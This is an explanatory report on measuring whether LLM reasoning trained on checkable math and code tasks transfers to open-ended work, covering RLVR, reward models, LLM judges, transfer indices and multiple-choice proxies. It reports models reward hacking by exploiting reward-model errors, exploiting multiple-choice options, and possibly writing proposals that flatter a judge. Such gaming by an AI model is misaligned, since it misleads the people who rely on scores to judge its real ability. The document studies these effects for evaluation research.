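# Measuring whether reasoning carries over to tasks without ground-truth answers

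## Training on checkable answers and the question of transfer

Developers teach large language models to reason largely by training them on problems whose answers a computer can check, usually math problems with numerical answers and coding problems with test suites. Much of what people want from a model can't be checked this way, such as an essay, advice on whether to change jobs, or a judgment about which experiment to run next. Researchers and AI companies disagree about whether training on checkable problems improves performance on these other tasks. Such improvement on one kind of task from training on another is called transfer, and there is no agreed way to measure it.

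A checkable task has a ground truth, a correct answer that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the output, and a program can grade attempts against it. An open-ended task has many acceptable outputs and no answer key.

### How the training works

The usual name for training on checkable tasks is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it the "de facto new major stage" of model building in a December 2025 review that Willison (2025) excerpted on his weblog. One well-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a procedure that starts from a base model (the model as it stands before the training in question) and repeats four steps:

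1. The model receives a question and writes 16 separate attempts, each with a stretch of reasoning followed by a final answer in a fixed format.
2. A verifier marks every attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the reference answer and awards 1 or 0; in programming it runs the code against test cases.
3. The training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with those of the other 15.
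4. It adjusts the model so that the better attempts become more probable and the worse ones less so, within limits on how far a single update can go.

Step 3 compares the attempts by calculating each one's advantage, A = (r − m) / s, where r is the attempt's reward, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. Then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the question does not push the model towards correctness. The method therefore depends on a base model that already gets some of the problems right some of the time.

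The accuracy reward depends only on the final answer. DeepSeek nonetheless found that its first experimental model, R1-Zero, began to reason at greater length and recheck earlier steps during training, without being given any examples of this. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

For the full R1 model, DeepSeek used 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to establish. (A proof in the formal language of a proof checker is checkable, so the border between the two kinds of task moves with the available tools.)

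Creative writing, editing and role-play have no reference answer for a verifier to check against, so developers use a reward model instead. They collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the preferred one labeled, and train a second model to predict the preference. The labels traditionally come from people, though another language model can supply them. The trained reward model can score any whole response. During reinforcement learning, that score replaces the verifier's 1 or 0, and the rest of the training loop can stay the same.

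A reward model is less trustworthy than a check against a known answer because it is a learned guess about what people like, and it makes errors. A model under training can learn to exploit those errors, which researchers call reward hacking. Guo and colleagues gave this as a reason for keeping reward models out of R1-Zero, and they ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps on tasks without a reliable signal. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first posted in 2024 and since updated, adds that preference rewards became feasible for R1 only after the earlier stages had made its reasoning solid.

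Developers use a reward model to assess responses during training, and an LLM judge, which is a language model with grading instructions, to assess them afterwards. DeepSeek published a typical set of instructions, under which the judge writes its own answer to the prompt, compares two responses with it, corrects any mistakes, considers whether each response is helpful, relevant and concise, and then gives one of five verdicts ranging from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". From the verdicts on many prompts, developers calculate a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the model's output to that of a fixed rival.

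### Why one score cannot settle it

A company that trains a model on mathematics would find it difficult to tell whether the model's advice to small businesses has improved.

- A test with an answer key is itself a checkable task. A better mark in a multiple-choice finance exam shows that the model picks more right options, which is a different activity from advising a shopkeeper about a loan.
- A test without an answer key needs a grader, whether a person, a panel of experts or an LLM judge.
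- Graders make errors, and training can change the size of those errors.
- A higher grade may therefore mean better advice, or advice that the grader overrates by more than before.

An imperfect grader can still measure improvement if its error stays the same before and after training. If the score is quality plus error, the difference between the two scores is the change in quality plus the change in error. A judge that gives every answer half a point too much doesn't affect the comparison, because the half point cancels out. But if the judge scores long answers too highly and training makes answers longer, the error grows and looks like an improvement in quality.

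Training against a reward model directly pushes a model toward the style a judge scores highly whenever the reward model and the judge favor the same style. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't create this direct pressure, because its reward doesn't score style. But it can still change the length, layout and tone of answers as a side effect, and these changes may affect the judge's scores. Using several measurements with different errors could in principle distinguish better reasoning from changes in style, which a single score cannot do.

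### Two early results

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares the company's first reasoning model, o1-preview, with the older GPT-4o on difficult open-ended prompts in many domains. Human trainers saw anonymized responses from both models and voted for the one they preferred. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural language tasks. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with checkable answers, GPT-4o scored 9.3% and o1-preview scored 44.6%.

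The gains were also uneven within GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. o1-preview beat GPT-4o by about 30 percentage points in physics, 20 in chemistry and 4 in biology. This fits the idea that the gains were largest where long calculation helps, though the company did not test this explanation. The preference vote was not an experiment on training either, because it compared two separate products and did not isolate reinforcement learning from their other differences.

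Four months later DeepSeek reported much more sweeping results for R1. The model had win rates of 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 92.3% on Arena-Hard, two sets of chat prompts for which GPT-4 judges the responses. Guo and colleagues presented these results as a sign of R1's "strong ability to intelligently handle non-exam-oriented queries". On a quick reading, they suggest that the benefits of training on mathematics and code transferred to ordinary conversation.

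A revised version of the paper gives scores for each stage of development, and these scores suggest a different conclusion. All scores are percentages, and the AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length. The revised AIME score for R1-Zero is higher than the original 71.0%.

| Model | Main training behind it | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RLVR on the base model | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
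| Dev1 | Imitation of a few thousand worked examples | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 plus RLVR | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | Imitation of reasoning and general text | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with verifiers and reward models | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The move from Dev1 to Dev2 comes closest to isolating RLVR. It added 15 points on AIME and under 6 on AlpacaEval, while the Arena-Hard score fell by almost 4. Guo and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning on reasoning had "limited influence" on benchmarks of user preference. The final stage, which introduced the reward models, added 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on Arena-Hard, but only 1.7 on AIME. DeepSeek had built the preference pairs for its helpfulness reward model using Arena-Hard's judging prompt format. The final responses may well have been better, but DeepSeek had trained the model towards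 something close to the judge's criteria, so a higher win rate was to be expected either way.

### The dispute over carry-over

Much of the argument's current vocabulary comes from Karpathy's essay *Verifiability* (November 2025). He wrote that neural networks automate tasks people can verify, whereas older software automates tasks people can specify. A model can practise a task if the environment is resettable (it can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). If a task does not meet these conditions, improvement has to come from hoped-for generalization ("fingers crossed") or from weaker methods such as imitation. Karpathy therefore expected models to improve quickly at mathematics and code, perhaps surpassing the best experts, and more slowly at creative and strategic work.

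This claim about mechanism is compatible with some transfer, but Karpathy questions how much occurs. In March 2026 he said of less measurable domains that "anything that feels softer is, like, worse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. A verifier for every kind of work would be one way around the problem. Rumours circulated in 2025 that OpenAI had one, but nothing concrete had shipped by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*.

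Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, interprets the evidence more optimistically. In *When AI builds itself*, which draws on internal data up to May 2026, the company argues that every capability it can measure has followed the same curve, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks in Anthropic's coding tool reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

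The company also tested research judgment. It took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%.

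Anthropic acknowledges that large gaps remain in choosing goals, and calls it "genuinely unclear" whether present training methods could close them. It guesses that research taste may be one more ability that models lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. Because Claude judged both measures, the company also ran the next-step test on 127 moments when the human's move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, which makes a blanket preference for model proposals unlikely but doesn't show whether newer models have also become better at writing proposals that appeal to the judge.

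The curve is limited evidence of transfer for two further reasons. First, Anthropic counts engineering problems without a clear specification as "open-ended", and some of these have results that anyone can check. In its own example, training jobs were crashing, and Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Advice and essays rarely have such checkable results. Second, Anthropic does not attribute the gains to training on checkable tasks, and Claude may have improved at this work because Anthropic trained it on similar work.

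In a June 2026 reply to Anthropic, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that performance on checkable tasks improves quickly, but that the improvement carries over only weakly to other tasks, where progress may level off at a lower plateau. Anthropic's observation that it has not yet seen progress slow is only weak evidence against this, because progress may not visibly slow until it is close to the plateau.

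By November 2026 the disagreement was shaping institutions' research agendas. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organization in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They described "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks" and complained that most evaluations of AI's ability to automate AI research use verifiable tasks. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. The evaluation group METR added more open-ended tasks to its test suite in the same month. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review identified the carry-over from verifiable tasks as the central question.

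The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks can widen even as scores on both improve. For example, a model might score 20 out of 100 on both kinds of task, and its successor a year later might score 80 on the checkable tasks and 40 on the open-ended ones. The gap would have grown from zero to 40 points, as Kapoor and his co-authors would expect, while the open-ended score would have doubled, as Anthropic would expect. We couldn't tell how much of that doubling came from training on checkable tasks without knowing what the same model would have scored without that training.

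## What it means for reasoning to transfer

Transfer is a causal quantity, so measuring it takes two copies of the same base model. A researcher trains one copy on a source task, such as mathematics, gives the other copy some control training, and compares their work on a target task, such as writing essays:

transfer = target quality after source training − target quality after control training

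If essays by the copy trained on mathematics score 60 out of 100 and essays by the control copy score 52, the transfer is 8 points. A negative result means the source training hurt performance.

The simplest control gives the second copy no further training, so the formula compares the model before and after the source training. This counts every effect of that training, including those that almost any training would have had. A stricter control trains the second copy on the same problems for the same number of updates, but removes one part of the training, such as the correct reward. The difference then measures what that part contributed.

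### Four things that resemble transfer

Reasoning transfers when training on one kind of task changes performance on another, so a high score alone doesn't show transfer. Suppose one model's essays earn 85 points with or without mathematics training, while another's earn 45 with it and 30 without. Only the second model shows transfer, even though the first writes better essays.

Direct training on the target task can also look like transfer. If a developer trains a model on both mathematics and essays, its essays may improve because of the essay training alone.

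Elicitation is harder to separate from transfer. A base model has learned to continue text, so even when it could answer a question, it may ramble past the answer or write it in a form the grading program can't read. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics alone. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, rose from 9.2% to 45.7%. Most questions have ten options, so guessing earns about 10%. Mathematics problems can't have taught the model much law or biology, so a large part of the gain probably came from knowledge it already had. Some other versions in the same study scored around 1%, far below guessing, which suggests that the program often couldn't find an answer in their output.

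Elicitation counts as transfer if the control is a model without the mathematics training, because that training did cause the gain. But eliciting an ability the model already has carries different practical implications from teaching it a new one. Some other training might elicit the same ability with less compute, and the gain should stop growing once the ability is fully elicited.

The formula is defined in terms of quality, so it also excludes style changes that merely please a judge. However, researchers only have scores to put into it.

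### Correct rewards and random rewards

Suppose a researcher trains two copies of a base model on the same mathematics problems for the same number of steps. Copy A receives the usual rewards for right answers, while copy B receives 1 or 0 at random, as in some real experiments. A perfect judge of essays then gives the base model 40 points, copy A 55 and copy B 52.

Both copies now write better essays, but copy B's rewards contained no information about which answers were right, so its 12-point gain must have come from something else. The updates may have strengthened the base model's existing habits, such as working through a question in order and stopping at the end. Copy A could have picked up the same habits. Its transfer is 15 points when measured against the untouched base model and 3 points when measured against copy B.

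Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved this model's essays by 15 points, and 3 of those points came from rewarding correct mathematics. The smaller figure matters more for forecasts, because a developer who hopes that ever more training on checkable tasks will keep improving a model's judgment needs the gains to come from rewarding correct answers.

In intermediate cases, a model picks up a general procedure from the source. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained the base model Qwen3-14B-Base to imitate long worked solutions to Countdown, a toy arithmetic game. Its score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond rose from 44.1% to 53.0%. Training the base model instead on varied mathematics solutions with the long reasoning removed raised the score only to 48.3%. Because the game involves no science, Ren and colleagues suggest that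 the model learned procedures such as checking a step and backtracking from a dead end. Whether to call this a new ability or elicitation depends on how well the base model could already do these things, which the final score doesn't measure.

### Why released models cannot show transfer by themselves

When a company releases a model that writes better business plans than its predecessor, outsiders don't know how many business plans it was trained on, because companies keep their training mixtures secret. These mixtures include open-ended tasks. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that production pipelines often combine verifiable rewards with reward models. The new model may also be larger or have been trained on more text. To isolate the effect of the mathematics training, outsiders would need a copy of the model trained the same way but without the mathematics,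 and they can't obtain one.

Improvement on a task that seems too obscure to have been in the training data, such as an old video game, is somewhat better evidence of transfer. But only the developer can confirm that the task was absent, and this confirmation would not show which part of the training helped. Researchers therefore rely mostly on models whose weights anyone can download, and on smaller models that they train themselves.

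### The Transferability Index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 downloadable reasoning models on 12 benchmarks. Four covered mathematics, and four covered other reasoning (code, science, planning and healthcare exams). The last four, which they called "non-reasoning", covered answering questions about a passage, following instructions, spotting false statements and using common sense about time.

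They summarized each model with a Transferability Index. For a group of benchmarks g, with B_g the set of benchmarks in it and |B_g| their number, the average relative gain is

ΔR_g = (1 / |B_g|) × Σ (R_model − R_base) / R_base

where R_model and R_base are the scores of the trained model and its base model on one benchmark, and the sum runs over all benchmarks in B_g. The two indices are

TI_other = 100 × ΔR_other / ΔR_math

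TI_non = 100 × ΔR_non / ΔR_math

An index of 50 means the average relative gain in that group was half the gain in mathematics. A negative index means scores in the group fell while mathematics scores improved.

Among the models with published indices, all nine trained by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating worked solutions, had a negative TI_non, ranging from −3.1 to −166.3. Five of the six trained by reinforcement learning had a positive one. These are before-and-after comparisons of models that differ in many ways, and some were trained on more than mathematics. General-Reasoner, which has the highest TI_other of the reinforcement learning group at 262.9, was also trained on subjects such as chemistry and business, so its index reflects direct training as well as transfer.

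Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of training methods, training three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. They trained the other two to imitate solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct final answers. One of these copies learned from solutions written in "thinking" mode, in which the larger model reasons at length before answering, and the other from solutions written without it.

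| Training | Mathematics average | "Non-reasoning" average | TI_other | TI_non |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.7 | 45.7 | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 53.2 | +79.6 | +29.3 |
| Fine-tuning, with thinking | 49.8 | 21.1 | +68.6 | −41.2 |
| Fine-tuning, without thinking | 32.3 | 29.0 | +741.5 | −250.2 |

The averages support the main finding, since only reinforcement learning improved both groups of tests. The indices are less reliable. The model fine-tuned without thinking scored higher on the "non-reasoning" tests than the one fine-tuned with thinking (29.0 against 21.1), but its index is six times as bad because the index divides by the gain in mathematics, which was small for this model. The same small denominator produces its index of +741.5 on the other reasoning tests, where the two fine-tuned models had similar scores.

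A single benchmark can also dominate the numerator. In the reinforcement learning run, the score on CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a relative gain of 182%. The other three "non-reasoning" scores rose by 9%, 1% and 14%. Without CoQA, the index would drop from +29.3 to about +4.6.

### What the "non-reasoning" tests measure

Huan and colleagues used four "non-reasoning" tests, all checkable tasks scored by accuracy. CoQA has reference answers, and MC-TACO is multiple choice. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, such as a required format or keyword. In HaluEval, the model has to tell factual statements from invented ones. The study is therefore evidence about transfer from mathematics to other checkable tasks. It did not test open-ended work such as writing an essay, giving advice or making a plan.

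The form of an answer can also sharply lower its score on such tests. Huan and colleagues report that the released Qwen3-14B model scores 90.5% on IFEval when it answers directly and 42.9% when it thinks first, though the weights are identical in both modes. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested the same model but deleted the thinking text before scoring, and the two modes scored 82.7% and 82.1%. In the developer's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the smaller Qwen3-8B scores slightly higher with thinking, at 85.0% against 83.0%. Most of the drop that Huan and colleagues recorded therefore probably occurred because the scoring program graded the thinking text as part of the answer.

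This may also explain some of the damage from fine-tuning. In one example, the model was supposed to repeat a request before writing anything else, but the version fine-tuned with thinking opened with a long discussion of what the user wanted. A human reader who saw only the final answer might not have noticed any decline. But this can't account for all of the damage, because the IFEval score of the model fine-tuned without thinking also fell, from 69.2% to 41.4%.

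The HaluEval scores are another reason for caution. Random guessing should score about 50%, but the two fine-tuned models scored 2.3% and 3.3%, which looks more like a failure to answer in the expected format than poor judgment of facts. The base model's score also depends on the test setup. Huan and colleagues recorded 35.7% for Qwen3-14B-Base, while Ren and colleagues recorded 54.7%.

### Does the training method decide?

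Later work has weakened the conclusion that reinforcement learning transfers and fine-tuning does not. Ren and colleagues reproduced the weak transfer by fine-tuning Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass through 20,480 mathematics solutions. When they trained for eight passes, several scores dipped at first, while the model's answers became very long, and then recovered. By the end, IFEval had risen from the base model's 64.2% to 68.9%, and HaluEval from 54.7% to 72.8%. Huan and colleagues had fine-tuned for only one and a half passes, so they may have measured their models during the dip.

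The amount of data also matters. Hou and colleagues used eight attempts per problem for reinforcement learning but only one correct solution per problem for ordinary fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned a model on as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, it nearly matched the reinforcement-learning model on general reasoning tests. Adding about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers closed the rest of the gap. The researchers suggest that failed attempts still contain useful intermediate steps. Like copy B in the thought experiment, a model can apparently gain from practice that doesn't end in right answers.

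*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 with a revised abstract that attributes transfer to on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own outputs, whether or not the method is reinforcement learning. This fits one of Hou and colleagues' findings, that solutions from a model close to the one in training generally worked better than solutions from a stronger one. It doesn't explain why Ren and colleagues got good transfer from another model's solutions after longer training.

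### How the choice of scale changes the answer

The Transferability Index has a more basic problem, which would remain even if every score were accurate. It compares the sizes of gains on different tests, but there is no agreed unit for comparing them.

Yin and colleagues supply four scores that show how much this matters. After they trained a small base model on mathematics with a verifier, its accuracy on the MATH500 mathematics test rose from 71.6% to 79.8%. Its win rate on the chat prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, with an LLM judge, rose from 4.3% to 29.9%. There are several reasonable ways to express the two gains:

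| Measure of gain | MATH500 (source) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (target) | Target gain ÷ source gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative to the starting score | 11.5% | 595% | 52 |
| Change in log-odds | 0.45 | 2.25 | 5.0 |
| Percentage points | 8.2 | 25.6 | 3.1 |
| Share of the remaining gap to 100% closed | 28.9% | 26.8% | 0.93 |

(The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and log-odds are their natural logarithm.)

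For the same models and scores, chat improved 52 times as much as mathematics when measured by relative gain, as in the Transferability Index, but slightly less than mathematics when measured by share of the remaining gap. The ratio of 52 is so high mainly because the base model scored only 4.3% on AlpacaEval. If it had started at 8.6%, the ratio would have been about 22.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains why none of these rows is the right one. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale, so one more degree is always the same increase in temperature. AI capability has no such scale. A person who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who scores 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. Moving from 20% to 30% on a benchmark may take a larger or smaller improvement than moving from 80% to 90%. Scores also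 have floors and ceilings, so 0% seldom means complete inability and 100% seldom means complete mastery.

Win rates have the same weakness, although they look more like natural units. If one model's answers were consistently slightly better than another's, a very discerning judge could pick them almost every time, and the win rate would be close to 100%. With a less discerning judge, the same two models would look nearly equal.

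Lewis accepts that benchmark scores can still rank models, as long as better work tends to earn a higher score. A researcher can therefore say that a model trained on mathematics beats its control on a given test, and the claim holds under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. People can sometimes also roughly rank the gaps, as when one is plainly far larger than another. But the ranking depends on sound scoring. In the IFEval results with thinking text, the same model scored far higher or far lower depending on how its output was scored.

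It also helps to compare the model with one trained directly on the target, because both take the same test. Yin and colleagues trained another copy of their base model on chat prompts with a reward model, and it reached a win rate of 61.2%. Training on mathematics improved the win rate, but by less than direct training did. The fraction of the direct gain it achieved again depends on the scale, at 45% in percentage points and 63% in log-odds. A second judge gave much lower win rates, 8.9% for the copy trained on mathematics and 21.9% for the copy trained on chat, but kept them in the same order.

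Transfer is better measured by how much direct training would produce the same score. In the same study, training on 5,000 mathematics prompts brought the win rate to 29.9%, while training on 1,000 chat prompts brought it to 34.8%. On this test, the 5,000 mathematics prompts were therefore equivalent to fewer than 1,000 chat prompts, and stretching the win-rate scale would not change that. The comparison leaves out the resources used to build the reward model, which had already been trained on a large collection of human preferences.

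## Tasks without an answer key and the multiple-choice tests used in their place

Tasks without an answer key differ in who could supply the answer, and when. The table lists five cases in order, starting with an ordinary task whose answer can be checked.

| Where the answer is | Example | Is there a ground truth? |
|---|---|---|
| The grader has it | A physics problem with a reference answer | Yes |
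| Someone else has it | A diagnosis, when the pathologist has the biopsy result and the grader has only the case notes | Yes |
| It will become known | The same diagnosis before the biopsy | Yes, but nobody knows it yet |
| Only expert agreement can settle it | Whether a legal memo raises the right issues | No |
| Experts disagree about it | Whether a short story is good | No |

A task can move up the table when its answer becomes available. Once the grader has read the pathologist's report, the diagnosis is as easy to mark as the physics problem. Some tests are designed to wait for answers in this way.

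Other tasks belong in several rows. A clerk can check whether the cases cited in a legal memo exist, but it takes other lawyers to judge whether the advice is sound. A legal test listed in *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines both kinds of check. Three judges grade each piece of work against a list of criteria, and work that contains a serious fabrication gets no credit even if it meets every criterion.

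A choice of research direction is harder to classify as having or lacking a ground-truth answer. A laboratory eventually learns how its chosen project turned out, but not how the rejected projects would have gone, and a well-chosen project can fail through bad luck. Experts looking back may still disagree about whether the choice was right.

A short story has no later outcome that could show whether it is good. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), an article from a research group that tracks AI progress, suggests submitting AI work to places where people already judge each other's work, such as story contests and law reviews. A prize would show that experienced judges liked the story, but their verdict is still an opinion.

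This kind of grading is slow and expensive, so developers often report scores on a stand-in test, which is a test in the same field with answers that can be checked. They treat a better score as a sign of better open-ended work.

### The GPQA test

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), one of the best-known stand-in tests, has four-option questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Experts wrote the questions to require reasoning that a web search could not replace. Expert validators then tried to answer them, as did skilled people from outside the field, who could use the web.

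Most published scores are for a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from another testing company, a question qualified if the expert validators answered it correctly and no more than one of three non-experts did. The questions are therefore hard for non-experts but have answers that specialists agree on.

When GPQA launched in 2023, experts scored 65% and non-experts 34%. These figures must describe a larger set of GPQA questions than Diamond, the subset to which Artificial Analysis attributes them. Under Diamond's selection rule, the expert validators answered every question correctly, and the non-experts can't have scored above 33%.

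Current models score far above both groups. GPT-6 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' ranking with 96.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has the best score that Vals AI recorded, 95.45% (189 of 198 questions). Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated.

### From a better GPQA score to transfer

Suppose a researcher trains a base model on mathematics and its GPQA Diamond score rises from 43% to 51%. To conclude that the model has also become better at open-ended scientific work, such as planning an experiment, the researcher needs three premises:

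1. The training did not cover the subjects in the test.
2. Picking the right option requires the reasoning that open-ended work requires.
3. The gain does not come from the answer format, from eliminating options or from leaked questions.

Researchers who control the training data can exclude science from it, as Ren and colleagues did when they trained a model on an arithmetic game. The training data for released models usually does include science. DeepSeek-R1's training included multiple-choice science questions, and WebInstruct, a collection of questions and answers from the web, also contains science. *BioAlchemy* (2026), which turns biology papers into training problems, reports about 50,000 biology problems in each of two other training sets and 29,000 in a third.

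Some training sets come closer to the test. *SHARP* (2025) describes a method for generating physics, chemistry and biology problems for reinforcement learning, and includes a chart of the 30 leading physics topics in GPQA. A developer could use such a chart to cover the test's topics without copying any questions. *WildSci* (2026) rewrites open research questions from scientific papers as multiple-choice questions, so training on them gives a model practice in both the subject and the format. If the model's GPQA score then rises, direct training is the obvious explanation.

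Even a training set of pure mathematics partly overlaps with GPQA. The sample questions on Vals AI's page include a titration and the energy levels of an oscillator, which both require calculation. A model that calculates more reliably will do better on these questions. This is real transfer, but only from mathematics to applied mathematics, and it is weak evidence of whether the model can choose a worthwhile experiment.

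### Recognizing an answer and producing one

One of the sample questions gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would make their energy levels distinguishable. A physicist would calculate the uncertainty in each level's energy from its lifetime, which gives about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state, and then look for a larger difference. The options are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. A test-taker who knows only that larger gaps are easier to see can pick 10⁻⁴ without calculating, because if a smaller gap were enough, the largest would be too, and the question would have more than one right answer.

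Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, formally distinguish producing an answer from choosing one. A question Q has a set of correct answers, A_Q. To produce a correct answer, a model has to find a member of A_Q among all the texts it could write. In a multiple-choice test, it receives one member of A_Q along with several wrong answers and only has to tell the correct answer from the wrong ones.

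The researchers measured the difference on 126 of the GPQA Diamond questions, all of which had a single correct answer and were specific enough, in the view of two annotators, to answer without options. The models saw only the question and wrote their own answers. A second model then compared each answer with the reference answer, which the researchers call answer matching. Scores were more than 20 percentage points lower than on the multiple-choice version, and the best models reached 60%.

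Lucky guesses explain part of this drop. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, correct for them with the formula

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

where A_MC is accuracy with the options, A_FT is accuracy on the same questions without them, and k is the number of options. E is the accuracy that remains unexplained if the model answers what it can and guesses the rest at random. For a model that scores 80% with four options and 60% without, E = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. Guessing therefore accounts for half of the 20-point difference, and the other half comes from information in the options.

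Studies in other fields have also found large gaps:

- *From Small to Large* (2026) reports results for twelve models on 2,576 medical questions. Average accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without. The two models specialized in medicine lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points.
- *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compares picking an option with calculating the answer in code. After a correction for guessing, picking was 20 to 39 points more accurate, even though the researchers accepted any calculated answer within 20% of the key. Faulty answer keys explained some of this, and the gap was 12 to 27 points once the researchers removed them.
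- In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the gap on questions about the news ranged from about 11 points for the strongest models to 21 for the weakest.

These gaps vary from model to model, and not always in the same direction, so they don't cancel out of a before-and-after comparison as a constant gap would. In the news study, stronger models had smaller gaps, and in the medical study, multiple choice made small models look closer to large ones than they were. Both tests understated the difference in ability between models, so a multiple-choice test could also understate an improvement. Chandak and colleagues found that some models changed places in the ranking when the options were removed. DeepSeek's R1-Distill Llama 70B, which learned to reason by imitating R1, was among those that fell considerably.

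A multiple-choice test with the options removed is still a test of short answers. Answer matching needs questions with one correct answer, and Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of their original multiple-choice questions, which skewed the rest towards science and mathematics. They note that the method doesn't suit tasks such as summarizing a text. Someone planning a research project must also decide which question to ask, and there is no reference answer to compare the plan with.

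### Gains that come from the options

Multiple-choice options can reveal the answer even without the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option from the options alone. On new questions it scored 39% on MMLU, a test of academic subjects where guessing gives 25%. On two ten-option tests, where guessing gives 10%, it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro and 34% on SuperGPQA, a larger test modeled on GPQA. Both ten-option tests were written with help from language models, which may leave detectable patterns in the wrong answers. GPQA's design included explicit measures against such shortcuts, so these figures do not apply to it directly.

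The experiment shows that the options contain usable information, but it doesn't show that models normally rely on it. Without special training, the same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when given the options without the questions.

Models that answer correctly without seeing the question are sometimes reasoning about the choices rather than relying on superficial cues. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models questions from three tests, with and without the question text. Letting the models reason first significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and test when they could see the question, and in 15 of 36 when they couldn't. When the researchers read the reasoning, they found that some models did use superficial cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more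 often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or inferred the missing question. On ARC, a test of school science, models' guesses at the missing question matched the original 83% of the time when they chose the correct answer and 9% of the time when they chose a wrong one.

Inferring a hidden question from its answer options takes knowledge and reasoning, so a model that gets better at it has become more capable in some way. But the skill depends on having a list of options, and requests for advice usually don't include one.

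The evidence most relevant to training comes from Raman and colleagues, who tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had to answer without options. Reasoning models generally had higher values of E than other models. Calculating an answer and then picking the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

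This suggests that training a model to reason may also train it to use the options. If so, part of a GPQA gain would not carry over to open-ended work. Suppose the model whose score rose from 43% to 51% also improves from 20% to 22% on the same questions without options. E then rises from 0.03 to 0.095. By this formula, better free answers account for 1.5 points of the 8-point gain, and better use of the options accounts for the other 6.5.

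Raman and colleagues found that multiple choice remained a good proxy if models did all their reasoning before seeing the options. This is easy to arrange for a model that can then pick an option without further reasoning. But many reasoning models start reasoning again when the options appear, so they can still work backwards from them. Making the wrong options harder to rule out did not reliably solve this problem.

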